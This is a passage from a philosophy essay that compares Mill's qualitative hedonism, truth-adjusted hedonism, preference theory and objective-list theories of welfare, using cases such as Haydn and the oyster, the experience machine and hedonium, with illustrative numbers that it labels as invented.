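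Mill thinks the judges' verdict is obvious. No intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool is more satisfied. Mill attributes this mainly to a sense of dignity, and he denies that the intelligent person is giving up happiness. He thinks anyone who says otherwise confuses happiness with contentment, which comes easily to a being that can enjoy very little. This is why he says it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Smart's electrode operator is contented in this way. Smart thinks that calling him happy or unhappy partly expresses an attitude, whereas Mill thinks the judges' verdict can be right or wrong.

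Saunders reads the judges' verdict as evidence of which pleasure is better, not what makes it better. He compares the judges to a jury, which tries to discover whether the defendant is guilty and can be mistaken. Not every choice counts as a verdict, since a judge who is tired of poetry may play pushpin for the evening without thinking it the better pleasure. A maximizer that could change the judges raises a separate problem.

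Many people know both kinds of pleasure and spend their lives on the lower kind. Mill answers that some of them are weak-willed, like people who ruin their health while knowing that health matters more. Others, he says, start out with high aspirations but lose them through overwork or bad company, because the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant". Both certainly happen, but together the two answers make it very hard for anyone's choice to count against the higher pleasures, since anyone who settles for the lower kind can be called weak-willed or no longer competent. Mill's test needs a way to check judges' competence without looking at what they choose.

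The refusal of intelligent people to become fools also does not establish Mill's conclusion that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, because someone who refuses is not choosing between two pleasures. They may refuse because they care what sort of person they are, which was one of Nozick's reasons for staying out of the experience machine. If so, their refusal suggests that something besides pleasure matters to them.

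### Two ways to count quality

Mill's text leaves open how much quality counts for. On one reading, each kind of pleasure has a finite weight:

value of a life = Σ qₖ·aₖ

Here aₖ is the amount of pleasure of kind k in the life (its intensity multiplied by its duration) and qₖ is the weight for that kind. Bentham's view is the special case in which every qₖ is 1.

On the other reading, any amount of a higher pleasure outranks any amount of a lower one. If H is the amount of higher pleasure in a life and L the amount of lower pleasure, then:

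life A is better than life B if H(A) > H(B), or if H(A) = H(B) and L(A) > L(B)

Philosophers call this a lexical ordering because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

Several scholars read Mill as making an absolute claim, that no quantity of a lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one. Saunders thinks they have overlooked the end of Mill's sentence, which limits the claim to quantities that the judges' nature is capable of. Boredom and death limit how much of any pleasure a human being can have. Suppose that a lifetime of pushpin can yield at most 1,000 units of pleasure, and that each unit of pleasure from poetry is worth 500 from pushpin. Three units of poetry are then worth 1,500, more than anyone could ever get from pushpin. A finite weight can therefore explain why a judge would refuse to trade poetry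 for any amount of pushpin that a human being could enjoy. Saunders adds that Mill claims so large a gap only between some pleasures, and thinks it would be odd to claim it for every difference in quality. Chess is higher than draughts and philosophy may be higher than poetry, so on the absolute reading the ideal life might give up even poetry for philosophy.

This is a persuasive interpretation of Mill, but it makes his view depend on limits that a very capable maximizer could remove. If the pushpin player lived longer and could not get bored, the 1,000 units could become a million.

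### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp (1997), in *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, introduced a case that removes one of these limits. As Saunders retells it, an angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, which lasts 77 years, or the life of an oyster, which has only the most basic pleasures but can last as long as you like.

For illustration, suppose that Haydn enjoys 100 units of pleasure a year, all of it higher, and the oyster 0.01 units a year, all of it lower. Haydn's life then contains 7,700 units. If higher pleasure has weight q, an oyster that lives for T years is better off than Haydn when:

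0.01·T > 7,700·q, or T > 770,000·q

| How pleasure counts | Haydn's life | Oyster life that beats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By amount alone (q = 1) | 7,700 | Anything over 770,000 years |
| Higher pleasure weighted 1,000 times | 7,700,000 | Anything over 770 million years |
| Higher pleasure outranks lower absolutely | 7,700 units of higher pleasure | None |

If higher pleasures get only a finite weight q, a long enough oyster life still outranks the human one, because some length of life exceeds 770,000·q whatever q is. On the absolute reading, the oyster never catches up because it has no higher pleasures. Ranking lives by their average pleasure doesn't avoid the problem either. As Saunders notes, we would then prefer being Haydn for one second to being an almost equally gifted composer for a hundred years. According to *Theories of Well-being*, some people are prepared to choose the oyster's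 life if it is long enough, so the case doesn't refute Bentham outright. But many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster's might be, and that view requires more than a finite weight.

Hedonium raises the same problem, with many minds in place of many years. In the earlier example, resources spent on minimal minds yielded fifty times as much pleasure as the same resources spent on human lives. If all the human's pleasure is higher and all the minimal mind's is lower, a weight above 50 is enough to make the human life the better use of resources. But if the maximizer finds a way to run the same minimal mind on a hundredth of the resources, the weight has to exceed 5,000, so better engineering could make a weight that once seemed high enough too low.

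The absolute reading avoids this problem, but it implies that a world with one extra minute of higher pleasure is better than a world in which billions of people also have good food, warm baths and sunny afternoons, unless those comforts help to produce higher pleasures. It also fits badly with the idea that quality is a matter of degree. Pleasures could be arranged in a long series from philosophy down to the oyster's, each only slightly lower than the one before. If a larger amount of the next pleasure could always make up for the small loss in quality, we could replace Haydn's life, step by step, with a long enough oyster's life. The absolute reading can block this only if, at some step, no quantity of the lower pleasure can match some given amount of the one just above it, and it is hard to believe that any two neighbours differ so much.

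One could avoid both problems by holding that repeated lower pleasures add less and less value to a life, so that their total approaches a limit. Bramble's view that a purely repeated pleasure adds nothing has a similar effect. Under either proposal, the oyster's life would not become the better one just by lasting longer, but a maximizer could still add value by creating new lives.

### Whether this is still hedonism

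Mill's critics have long argued that he cannot rank pleasures by quality and remain a hedonist. If "better" just means "more pleasant", then Haydn's pleasures differ from the oyster's only in quantity, which is Bentham's view. If it means something else, then something other than pleasure has value. Saunders quotes two classic statements of this dilemma. F. H. Bradley argues that you cannot compare a little of a higher pleasure with a lot of a lower one without a common unit, and that only quantity provides one. E. F. Carritt compares Mill to someone who says he cares only about money, but insists that it be honestly earned.

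Bradley is right that Mill needs an exchange rate, but the weight q can serve as one without being an amount of pleasure. It is much harder to see how anyone could discover q. Suppose that a competent judge will give up twenty hours of pushpin for one hour of poetry, but no more. The two pleasures might be equally intense and poetry have a weight of 20, or poetry might be twenty times as intense and both have a weight of 1. The judge's choice fixes only the product of weight and intensity, so it cannot show that Mill is right and Bentham wrong.

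Mill points out that Bentham needs the judges too, because only people who have felt both of two pains can say which is sharper. That is fair, but it shows only that amounts are also hard to measure. Saunders suggests that we might be infallible about the intensity of our own pleasures, though not about their quality. A judge could then report the intensity first and attribute the rest of the preference to quality. But if, as Bramble argues, we can fail to notice that a refrigerator's whine is making us miserable, we are not infallible about intensity either.

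Saunders replies to Carritt's complaint with an example about wine. Someone who cares only about wine and, other things being equal, wants as much of it as possible might still choose a glass of fine claret over a bottle of something nasty. This person cares only about wine, but also cares which wine it is.

This shows that Mill can consistently accept the claim that only pleasures have value in themselves and reject the claim that a pleasure's value depends only on how pleasant it is. The wine lover accepts the counterpart of the first claim and rejects the counterpart of the second. But the arguments for hedonism in the previous section support the second claim, if they support anything. Rawlette and Sinhababu say that we feel the goodness of pleasure in its pleasantness. If so, two equally pleasant experiences should be equally good. A follower of Mill therefore needs some other reason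 to think that pleasure is the only good.

Philosophers have tried to answer Carritt by placing the quality in the pleasure itself. Mill says that pleasures differ in kind, and Michael Hauskeller agrees that a hedonist can recognize more than one kind. On this view, the pleasure of reading a poem differs from the pleasure of a warm bath as a pleasure, not just in its cause, much as scarlet and crimson are different reds. This seems true to experience. But a difference in kind does not establish a difference in rank, since nobody thinks scarlet is a better red just because it is different. Saunders explains the rank by saying that higher pleasures exercise our higher faculties and contribute more to a flourishing life. If so, the exercise of those faculties seems to add the value, as Carritt suspected.

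A more radical answer is that by "pleasure" Mill means the enjoyable activity rather than a feeling it causes. We can say that punting (poling a flat-bottomed boat along a river) gives us pleasure, or that it is one of our pleasures. Saunders tentatively prefers to read Mill in the second way, while Crisp prefers the first. If the activity is the pleasure, then the quality of the activity is the quality of the pleasure, and ranking pleasures by quality does not rely on an outside standard. Saunders accepts that if hedonism concerns only mental states, Mill is not a hedonist on this reading.

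David Brink thinks that Mill held a non-hedonistic theory on which developing one's capacities is itself the good. The review of his book *Mill's Progressive Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that Mill may value this development because it gives us access to better pleasures. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* points out, Mill defined utilitarians as people who think pleasure is the only intrinsic good, so if Brink is right, Mill wasn't a utilitarian by his own definition.

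### Pleasure taken in what is true

Fred Feldman developed a modern view related to Mill's in his 2004 book *Pleasure and the Good Life*. Like the critics whom Bramble answers, he doubts that all pleasures share one feeling. He therefore defines pleasure as an attitude, which he calls attitudinal pleasure. You take pleasure *in* something, such as the fact that your friend has recovered, much as you believe or hope that something is so. A pleasant sensation is one that you take pleasure in having.

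Once pleasures have objects, a theory can weight them by their objects. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, gives a formula for an adjustment that Feldman suggests. If you take pleasure of intensity I in some state of affairs, it contributes:

- I, if the state of affairs is actual
- n·I, if it is not, where n lies between 0 and 1 and is well below 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that life outside the experience machine would give you 100 units of pleasure, all taken in real things, and life inside would give you 300. Of those 300 units, 240 would come from friendships and achievements that don't exist, and 60 from things that are real even in the machine, such as the taste of a peach or the steps of a valid proof. If the pleasure taken in unreal things is multiplied by n = 0.1, life in the machine is worth 60 + 0.1 × 240 = 84, and you are better off outside.

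The result depends on the numbers, as it did with the oyster. In this example each unit of pleasure in the machine is worth 0.28 of a unit outside, so a machine that gave you more than about 357 units would be better than life outside. Even if false pleasures counted for nothing, the true ones would still count in full, so a machine that gave you more than 500 units would still be better.

Berkovski uses a dessert example to show which pleasures the discount doesn't apply to. You enjoy what seems to be cheesecake, but the cook has made it out of chicken. Your pleasure is false if you are enjoying the fact that you are eating cheesecake, but not if you are enjoying the taste, because you really are experiencing that taste. Someone who enjoys a bare sensation can't be wrong in this way about what they are enjoying, so the discount doesn't reduce the value of the electrode operator's pleasure.

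The adjustment also has an awkward result for Smart's sadist, who is delighted by torments he only imagines. His pleasure is false, so it counts for little. If the torments were real, the same delight would count in full and he would be better off, even though his victims' suffering would make the world much worse. Berkovski finds a different rule in Aristotle. It multiplies a pleasure by the goodness of the activity it belongs to, using a negative number for bad activities. That rule makes the sadist's pleasure in real torments bad for him, but it relies on a prior judgement about which activities are good.

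Berkovski, following G. E. Moore's objection to Mill, thinks the truth adjustment has the same fault. If a true pleasure is worth more than an equally intense false one, then truth adds to welfare without adding pleasure. Feldman can reply that the object is part of the pleasure, so a real friendship and an imaginary one give different pleasures. Berkovski answers that we could just as well use the word "desk" for a desk plus the phone on it, but we would learn nothing about desks by doing so.

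Berkovski is right that pleasure is no longer the only thing that determines welfare, but he goes too far in saying that modified hedonism has become indistinguishable from its rivals. In Feldman's formula, truth only multiplies pleasure, so a truth you don't enjoy adds nothing to your welfare. On an objective-list theory that includes knowledge, knowing that truth could be good for you even if it bored you. The two theories therefore have different implications for a scholar who has stopped enjoying the work.

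Feldman offers the truth adjustment to people troubled by false pleasures, but he isn't troubled by them himself. According to the review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks these people are looking at the deceived life from outside when they should imagine living it.

### Which cases these views answer

| View | Electrode | Experience machine | Hedonium |
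| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mill, finite weights | Worse than a life of higher pleasures, if the weight is large enough | Not answered | Answered only until minimal minds become cheap enough |
| Mill, absolute ranking | Worse than any life with more higher pleasure | Not answered | Answered |
| Truth-adjusted hedonism | Not answered | Discounted by a finite factor | Not answered |

Mill's view counts against the electrode only when it replaces a higher pleasure. Mill can say that Smart's operator is worse off if he would otherwise have spent his evenings reading Homer, but the electrode may be an improvement if he would have spent them half asleep with a beer. Mill also describes happiness as "not a life of rapture" but a life of many and various pleasures, more active than passive. He says this partly because he thinks rapture cannot last longer than hours or days, and the electrode would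 make it last longer.

The verdict on the electrode also depends on what competent judges would say, and the operators would be well qualified because they know both pleasures. Smart stipulates that the current does them no harm, so if most of them calmly preferred it to poetry, Mill could not say that they had lost their capacity for poetry. He would have to accept their verdict. No one can judge hedonium's pleasure in this way, because a mind without memory cannot compare two pleasures and no human being has experienced what hedonium feels. The table's entries for hedonium therefore rely on a guess, based on how simple its mind is, that its pleasure is of a lower kind.

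The experience machine is harder for Mill because it can supply poetry and philosophy. Someone in the tank can really follow a proof or be moved by a poem. Saunders gives Mill two answers. If pleasures are activities, the machine can offer an illusion of punting but not the pleasure of punting. If they are mental states, we may exercise some higher faculties only in real life, and people who had tried both might prefer reality. The first answer works, but only by giving up the idea that welfare depends only on how experiences feel. The second is an untested guess about what people would prefer. Nozick's customers could compare the two each time they came out of the tank, and it isn't obvious that most of them would want to stay out.

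Truth-adjusted hedonism has the same trouble with hedonium as with the electrode, because a minimal mind that enjoys its own sensation is not mistaken about anything. A defender of Feldman could reply that a mind with no beliefs cannot take pleasure *in* anything, and so has no pleasure in his sense. But this reply depends on the claim that every pleasure has an object. The reviewer of Feldman's book doubts that claim, since psychologists and common sense both allow that someone can be in a good mood about nothing in particular.

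A hedonist could combine the two views by multiplying each pleasure by a weight for its quality and a discount for its falsehood. The electrode and hedonium would then score low on quality, and much of what the machine offers would score low on truth. The reviewer of Feldman's book notes that enough adjustments of this kind produce "hedonisms" whose verdicts nearly match those of Moore, who rejected hedonism. A maximizer could also outweigh any finite multipliers by producing more pleasure. An absolute ranking of pleasures would prevent this, but the maximizer might then mass-produce whichever minds take the fewest resources to make and can still enjoy philosophy.

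## Replacing pleasure with preferences or a list of goods

A hedonist who adjusts how pleasure counts until the verdicts match Moore's might ask why welfare has to consist only of pleasure. A utilitarian can still add up everyone's welfare while taking it to consist of satisfied preferences or the goods on a list.

### Wanting the real thing

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the utilitarian economist Harsanyi starts from what people want. He points out that we want states of the world, such as money, success and other people's love, as well as states of mind. He thinks people want to actually have these things rather than live in a fool's paradise, so a perfect illusion of love would leave their desire for love unmet.

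Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a simple way to turn this into a sum. Fulfilled desires add to a person's welfare, unfulfilled ones subtract from it, and stronger desires count for more. Suppose someone wants to have real friends, write a good novel and feel happy. Outside the experience machine, they would have the friends but would not write the novel and would feel little happiness. Inside, they would feel happy and falsely believe they had the friends and had written the novel. The desire strengths below are invented.

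| Strength of the wish for friends / novel / happiness | Welfare outside | Welfare inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 / 6 / 5 | 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 | −10 − 6 + 5 = −11 |
| 10 / 6 / 20 | 10 − 6 − 20 = −16 | −10 − 6 + 20 = 4 |

The person in the top row is better off outside the machine, even though their life there is rather miserable. They want certain people to know them and care about them, and the machine contains no such people. They would be worse off inside even if they never found out, because they want friends and not just the belief that they have some. The person in the bottom row wants real friends just as much but is better off in the machine, because their wish to feel happy is stronger. So preference theory condemns the machine only for some people, depending on what they want and how strongly they want it.

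It also depends on counting preferences about things outside the mind. On the view Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism, only preferences about one's own experiences count. This view is attractive in cases like Freud's. Near the end of his life he refused painkillers because he preferred a clear head in great pain to a muddled euphoria. A Preference-Hedonist can say that his life went better for it without calling the pain pleasant. But you can't tell from inside the machine whether your friends are real, so on this view their unreality does you no harm.

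A theory on which satisfying any of a person's desires makes their life better is too broad. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but they never meet again. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life better. What he calls the Success Theory avoids this result by counting only preferences about one's own life. On this theory, if an exile can never hear from his children again, his own life is no worse if an avalanche kills one of them. But it is worse if their lives go badly because of how he raised them, since he wanted to be a good parent and wasn't.

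The restriction also helps answer the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who accuses Harsanyi of double counting in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*. Suppose a treat would give 10 units of happiness to an orphan, or 8 to a child with five doting relatives. The relatives will never hear of it, but each wants the child to be happy, and we count each wish that comes true as 1 unit of welfare. Giving the treat to the second child then counts as 13 units of welfare, although it produces less happiness. Ng concludes that utilitarians should go back to counting happiness. A Success theorist can reply that the relatives' wishes are about somebody else's life and don't belong in the sum.

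If the exile's failure harms him although he never learns of it, Parfit sees no reason why it should stop harming him once he is dead, since death only guarantees that he won't find out. A preference theorist of this kind has to reject a claim that Bramble took as obvious, that nothing can benefit the dead.

### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

People often want things because they have their facts wrong. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B in the belief that it works best, when A is the right treatment and B would do almost nothing. Preference theorists therefore distinguish:

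- Actual preferences, which people reveal in what they choose and say.
- Informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it.
- Ideal preferences, which they would have if they were also more rational, for instance if they reasoned with great care and in a calm state of mind.

Writers draw these lines in different places. Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* uses a person's "true" preferences to mean ideal ones in this sense. Whichever form the correction takes, Harsanyi thinks the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants, a principle he calls preference autonomy. We can still say that people want things that are bad for them, but we should mean that what they want now conflicts with what they want at a deeper level.

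Harsanyi applies this to drug addicts. He takes an addict's real preference to be whatever the addict decides after careful reflection. That may be to carry on, or it may be to quit, even if the addict can't resist the next dose. He makes an exception for compulsions such as endless hand-washing, which he doesn't count as real preferences. Harsanyi would presumably also say that the electrode is good for Smart's electrode operator if the operator calmly reviews the facts and keeps it.

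A utilitarian also needs a reason to maximize the satisfaction of everyone's preferences. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare tries to derive one from the logic of moral language. On his view, to say that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it for every situation just like this one, whichever position you occupy in it. So you have to imagine yourself in each affected person's position, with that person's desires instead of your own, and you would then want those desires to be satisfied. Since you must give every position equal weight, you end up prescribing whatever best satisfies people's desires overall. The desires Hare counts are those people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused. Peter Singer defended this kind of utilitarianism for many years.

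### Parfit's addict

Parfit uses an imaginary drug to show a strange consequence of adding up desires by their strength. Someone offers you an injection that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes painful if it goes unmet for an hour. You will have ample supplies for life, and your days will otherwise go on as they do now.

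If the morning craving has a strength of 10 and your standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3, then satisfying the craving and frustrating the wish adds 7 units to your welfare every day. Over forty years that comes to more than 100,000 units. This implies that whoever injected you has done you an enormous favour, which hardly anyone can believe.

Parfit shows that we can't simply leave out desires that you would prefer not to have. Someone in agony desperately wants it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, but we can't ignore it. Parfit instead counts only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You prefer a life without the drug, and you would still prefer it after the injection. Your cravings don't count separately, because you took them into account when you formed that preference.

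The case resembles Smart's electrode without the pleasure. Someone who switches on the current every evening satisfies a powerful desire each time. On the summing view, each satisfaction adds to his welfare, even if, like a rat pressing its lever, he might not be enjoying it. If only global preferences count, the electrode adds to his welfare only if he would choose a life that contains it.

Global preferences also offer a new answer to the choice between Haydn and the oyster. Parfit compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is always just barely worth living. If we sum the desires satisfied each day, the endless life eventually comes out better. But most of us would prefer the fifty years, and if that global preference decides which life is better, we don't have to claim that higher pleasures outrank lower ones absolutely. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman similarly argues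 that the value of a life depends on the order of events in it. A life that rises from a deprived childhood to a contented old age differs in value from one that declines in the opposite direction, even if their separate moments add up to the same total. A utilitarian can accept this, because utilitarianism sums welfare across individuals and needn't calculate each individual's welfare by summing moments. Because these views only concern how to value a single life, they put no limit on how much value extra lives can add.

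The global version has trouble with creatures that have no preferences about their lives as a whole. Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, argues that it is the same theory as one popular among social scientists, on which your life goes well insofar as you are satisfied with it as a whole. A baby has no view about its life as a whole, and presumably neither does a mouse. Yet some things are surely good and bad for them, and it would be odd if a mouse's pain didn't matter to its welfare. So a preference theorist probably needs to count passing desires, at least for some creatures, and then needs another way to deal with the addict.

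### The machine turned on preference theory

Many philosophers think that the experience machine counts against hedonism but not against preference theory. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017), Lowe and Stenberg argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for preference theory. Bramble's survey article *The Experience Machine* also questions the received view.

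The first objection to preference theory closely follows the familiar one against hedonism. Suppose Victor's strongest wish is to spend his life in the experience machine, and he cares little about real friends or real work. Once inside, he has what he most wants, so preference theory implies that his life is going very well. If you think a life among imaginary friends is a poor one, it is hard to see why wanting it would make it good. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) raises the same difficulty about someone who wants only to *feel* satisfied.

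Lowe and Stenberg also ask whether someone who accepts preference theory should want to *form* a desire to plug in. Suppose you have no such desire now but could acquire one, perhaps by hypnosis. Outside the machine, many of your desires will go unfulfilled, because friends move away and publishers reject novels. If your only strong desire were to be in the machine, it could be fulfilled every day for the rest of your life. If welfare is measured by fulfilled desires, that looks like a reason to acquire the desire.

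A preference theorist can accept the verdict on Victor. Fletcher, in *Desire-fulfilment theory*, describes a general strategy for awkward cases, which is to concede that the theory has the implication but deny that the implication is false. Harsanyi's principle of autonomy supports this reply, since Victor has made no mistake by his own standards. The reply also fits Nozick's original case, because most of Nozick's readers don't want to plug in and Victor does. But many people came to preference theory because life in the tank struck them as empty, and Victor's life may strike them the same way.

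Another reply is that Victor would not want the machine if he were fully informed. This is a weak guess, because Victor may know exactly what he is choosing. Heathwood complains in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that writers bring in ideal desires as a "deus ex machina" whenever an objection comes up. He adds that a fully informed person could still change their mind about what they want for its own sake. Parfit illustrates the limits of information with John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, even though he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics. Sidgwick's answer to the possibility of such people was that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. This definition excludes counting grass and may exclude the machine, but it assumes that some things are worth wanting and others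 aren't, which preference theory was supposed to avoid.

Global preferences ruled out the injection, but I doubt that a preference theorist can also use them to rule out the trip to the hypnotist. Lowe and Stenberg could reply that the convert to the machine has no regrets, whereas the addict always regrets the addiction.

 

Parfit's own way of handling changed preferences makes matters worse here. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would be content with either choice once he had made it. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, he thinks that staying in gives him the better evening. By the same test, someone who would be overjoyed in the machine and only mildly glad to be outside it should plug in. A theorist could count only the preferences you have beforehand, but then a man who dreaded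 fatherhood at twenty and treasures it at forty has gained nothing by the change. (All this gets harder when somebody else can rewrite your preferences to fit the world, as in the thought experiment of Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*.)

Baber (2008) argues in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* that the machine can't support any theory of welfare. In Baber's view, the thought experiment presupposes preference theory, so it can't establish that theory, and people who hold other theories shouldn't accept its terms. That seems right if the question is "Would you plug in?", since your answer reveals what you want, and only a preference theorist thinks this settles what is good for you. It seems less right if the question is which life is better for the person who lives it. Bramble, a hedonist, tried to consider only that question and still found that plugging in didn't seem best.

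### Why Singer changed his mind

Singer left preference theory for hedonism, although people usually move the other way in response to the experience machine. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, he traces the change mainly to his loss of confidence in Hare's argument. He eventually decided that nothing in Hare's framework made it irrational to refuse to use words like "ought" and "good". Preference utilitarianism had come out of that framework, and giving the framework up left him free to think that some things are good whether or not anyone prefers them.

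de Lazari-Radek and Singer explain the connection in a post about their book on Sidgwick. If all reasons start from desires, it is hard to make sense of a good that you have no desire for. If reason can show us that something is worth wanting, we can ask what it would be rational to want, and they follow Sidgwick in answering that it is certain states of mind. In the interview, Singer adds that he had come to doubt whether satisfying "somewhat crazy preferences" is really good, and that a universe without conscious beings would have no value in it. According to Singer, in *Twenty Questions*, the final push came from de Lazari-Radek's criticism of preference utilitarianism and her response to the experience machine.

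Most of these reasons count against preferences without favouring pleasure over a list of goods. If things can be good for us whether or not we want them, then friendship and knowledge might be among them. Crazy preferences are a problem for a preference theorist, but a list theorist can dismiss the grass-counter's project as easily as a hedonist can. And a universe without consciousness might lack value only because nobody in it can benefit, which doesn't show that beings who can benefit do so only through their experiences. Singer doesn't claim certainty, but he calls hedonistic utilitarianism the most defensible view he can see.

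### A list of goods

Parfit suggests that an objective list might contain knowledge, moral goodness, raising children well, rational activity, developing one's talents and awareness of true beauty. Other versions add friendship, achievement and pleasure. Parfit also mentions things that might be bad for us, such as betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. A person in the experience machine would lose most of the goods on these lists, for different reasons.

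| Item | What becomes of it in the machine |
| --- | --- |
| Friendship and love | Nobody else is there to know you or love you back |
| Being a good parent | You have the experience of raising children but no children |
| Achievement | The machine supplies the experience of success, and you accomplish nothing |
| Moral goodness | You may mean well, but the people you seem to help don't exist |
| Knowledge | Most of your beliefs about your own life are false, though you can still follow a proof |
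| Awareness of beauty | This partly survives, since the music you hear may really be beautiful |
| Pleasure | This survives in full |

These losses don't depend on what you want, so a list theorist can say that Victor is missing out. Hedonium does even worse, because it may have nothing on the list except pleasure. The electrode is a harder case, because Smart's operator does his share of work and could also have friends and children. He might have every item on the list and a few hours of bliss in the evening. If pleasure is on the list, the electrode makes his life better unless it takes time away from something more valuable.

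A list theorist who includes pleasure and gives each item a finite weight is in the same position as Mill, since enough pleasure can make up for the loss of anything else. Suppose life outside the machine would give you 100 units of welfare from pleasure and 200 from everything else, 300 in all. A machine that offered 350 units from pleasure alone would be better for you. Leaving pleasure off the list would prevent this, but then a pleasant life would be no better than a dreary one with the same achievements.

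### Goods that one must also enjoy

On a list theory, people can also seem to benefit from goods they care nothing about. A scientist might have made important discoveries and have loyal friends and a loving family, yet feel nothing for any of them and not mind losing them. On a simple version of the theory, her life is going very well, but it is hard to believe that these things are doing her much good.

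According to Parfit, hedonists ask whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good for someone who neither enjoyed them nor wanted them to continue. They answer no and infer that the value must lie in the enjoyment. Parfit points out that they are assuming the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. A hybrid theorist denies this and holds that a good life consists of worthwhile things that one also enjoys or wants. Parfit suggests that enjoyment and goods such as knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and beauty might each have little or no value without the other.

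The simplest way to write this down is as a product:

value = e × g

Here e is how much you enjoy something and g is how good it is apart from your enjoyment. The scientist's friendships have a high g, but her e is 0, so they are worth nothing to her. If you enjoy an evening with a friend to degree 5 and the friendship also rates 5, the evening is worth 5 × 5 = 25. The hedonists' test gives the wrong answer when values multiply. Removing the enjoyment leaves no value, but so does removing the friend, so the same reasoning would also "prove" that all the value was in the friend.

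The product also deals with the electrode case. If stimulating one's own brain has a g of 0, no increase in the current adds anything. Finite weights do not have this effect. The same goes for enjoying imaginary friends in the machine, though enjoying its music would still count.

The formula has trouble with harmless pleasures that have no worthy object, such as a warm bath or a baby's delight in its own toes. Most of us think these make a life a little better, but they don't if their g is 0. If their g is small but positive, it is hard to explain why the electrode's pleasure should not have a positive g too, and then a strong enough current would again make wireheading the better life. Parfit leaves these cases open, since he says only that pleasure in *many* other kinds of object has no value. Agony also seems bad for you even if it isn't about anything, so a hybrid theory probably has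 to count pain as hedonists do and make only the value of pleasure depend on its object. That may be the correct view, but it is more complicated than the formula.

### Whether the list is arbitrary

Critics complain that a list theorist writes down whatever seems attractive and can't explain what the items have in common. Harsanyi makes this objection to the philosopher Tim Scanlon, who holds that people desire friendship and similar goods because they see that these things are good for them. Harsanyi instead thinks such things are good for us because human beings share basic desires for them. He imagines creatures who have no wish for company and can't enjoy it. Friends might still be useful to them, but friendship would have no value for them in itself.

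Harsanyi's example is persuasive, but his creatures neither want company nor enjoy it, so a hybrid theorist would also expect friendship to do nothing for them. To favour preference theory over a hybrid theory, an example would have to separate what someone wants from what is worth wanting. The grass-counter example does this, and many of us think that he is wasting his life even though he gets what he wants.

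The objection that list theories leave their goods unexplained also applies to hedonism, which is a list with one item. A hedonist who says that pleasure is good because of how it feels can explain no further, and a list theorist reaches that point with several goods. Preference theorists explain every good by saying that we want it. But Parfit observes that a list theorist will reverse this explanation and say that we want others not to deceive us because deception is bad for us. Neither side can assume its own order of explanation when arguing against the other. Still, if two theories fitted the cases equally well, the one with fewer unexplained goods would be preferable, so the list theorist has to justify the extra goods by getting more cases right.

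Harsanyi's second complaint is harder to answer. He describes Peter, a gifted young man who could be a good mathematician or a good historian, and who chooses history because he expects it to give him a more satisfying life. An observer might tell Peter that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable. If Peter has no interest in that standard, Harsanyi can't see what rational argument would show that he ought to follow it. A list theorist can agree about Peter, since both careers offer knowledge and achievement and the list need not rank them. But a utilitarian who adds up the goods on the list has to decide how much knowledge makes up for the loss of a friendship, and if the people concerned would weigh the two differently, it isn't obvious whose weighting should count.

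Accepting a list of goods does not by itself justify forcing them on people either. Parfit counts the loss of liberty among the possible bads, and a hybrid theorist can add that people rarely enjoy what others force on them. Whether these considerations outweigh the benefits in a given case again depends on how much weight each is given.

### Defending utilitarianism or giving it up

Whether these theories defend utilitarianism or abandon it depends partly on what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes utilitarianism as the view that well-being is to be maximized, which leaves open what well-being is. By that definition, a preference theorist or list theorist who adds up everyone's welfare is a utilitarian. This broad usage is not new. Harsanyi uses the name "ideal utilitarianism" for the theory that Moore published in 1903, which adds up valuable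 states of mind such as those involved in friendship and the appreciation of art, though Harsanyi thinks preference utilitarianism is the only form consistent with preference autonomy. Hare says that whether to call his own theory utilitarian is "largely a matter of terminology".

The classical utilitarians used the word "utilitarian" more narrowly, and by Mill's definition anyone who replaces pleasure with preferences or a list of goods is no longer one. Those who do so because of hedonium have accepted the original argument against the classical theory. They also lose some of its appeal. Bentham had one thing to measure, and anyone who has had a toothache can see why it matters. Preference theorists have to choose between actual and ideal preferences, and list theorists have to decide how to weigh goods such as knowledge and love against each other.

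List theorists may also find it hard to limit their use of intuitions to questions about welfare. If the emptiness of life in the tank is good evidence that pleasure isn't everything, then our horror at what Allan did to Phoebe looks like good evidence that maximizing isn't everything. Singer can consistently resist this argument, since he says he has, if anything, become more ready to reject everyday moral intuitions over the years. So can Harsanyi and Hare, who argue from a principle about autonomy and from the logic of moral language, respectively, and could keep their theories even if everybody were happy to plug in. But list theorists get most of their evidence from reactions to cases, so to remain utilitarians they need a reason to trust those reactions about what is good for people and distrust them about what we may do to people.

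## The reply that the examples maximize a poor stand-in for welfare

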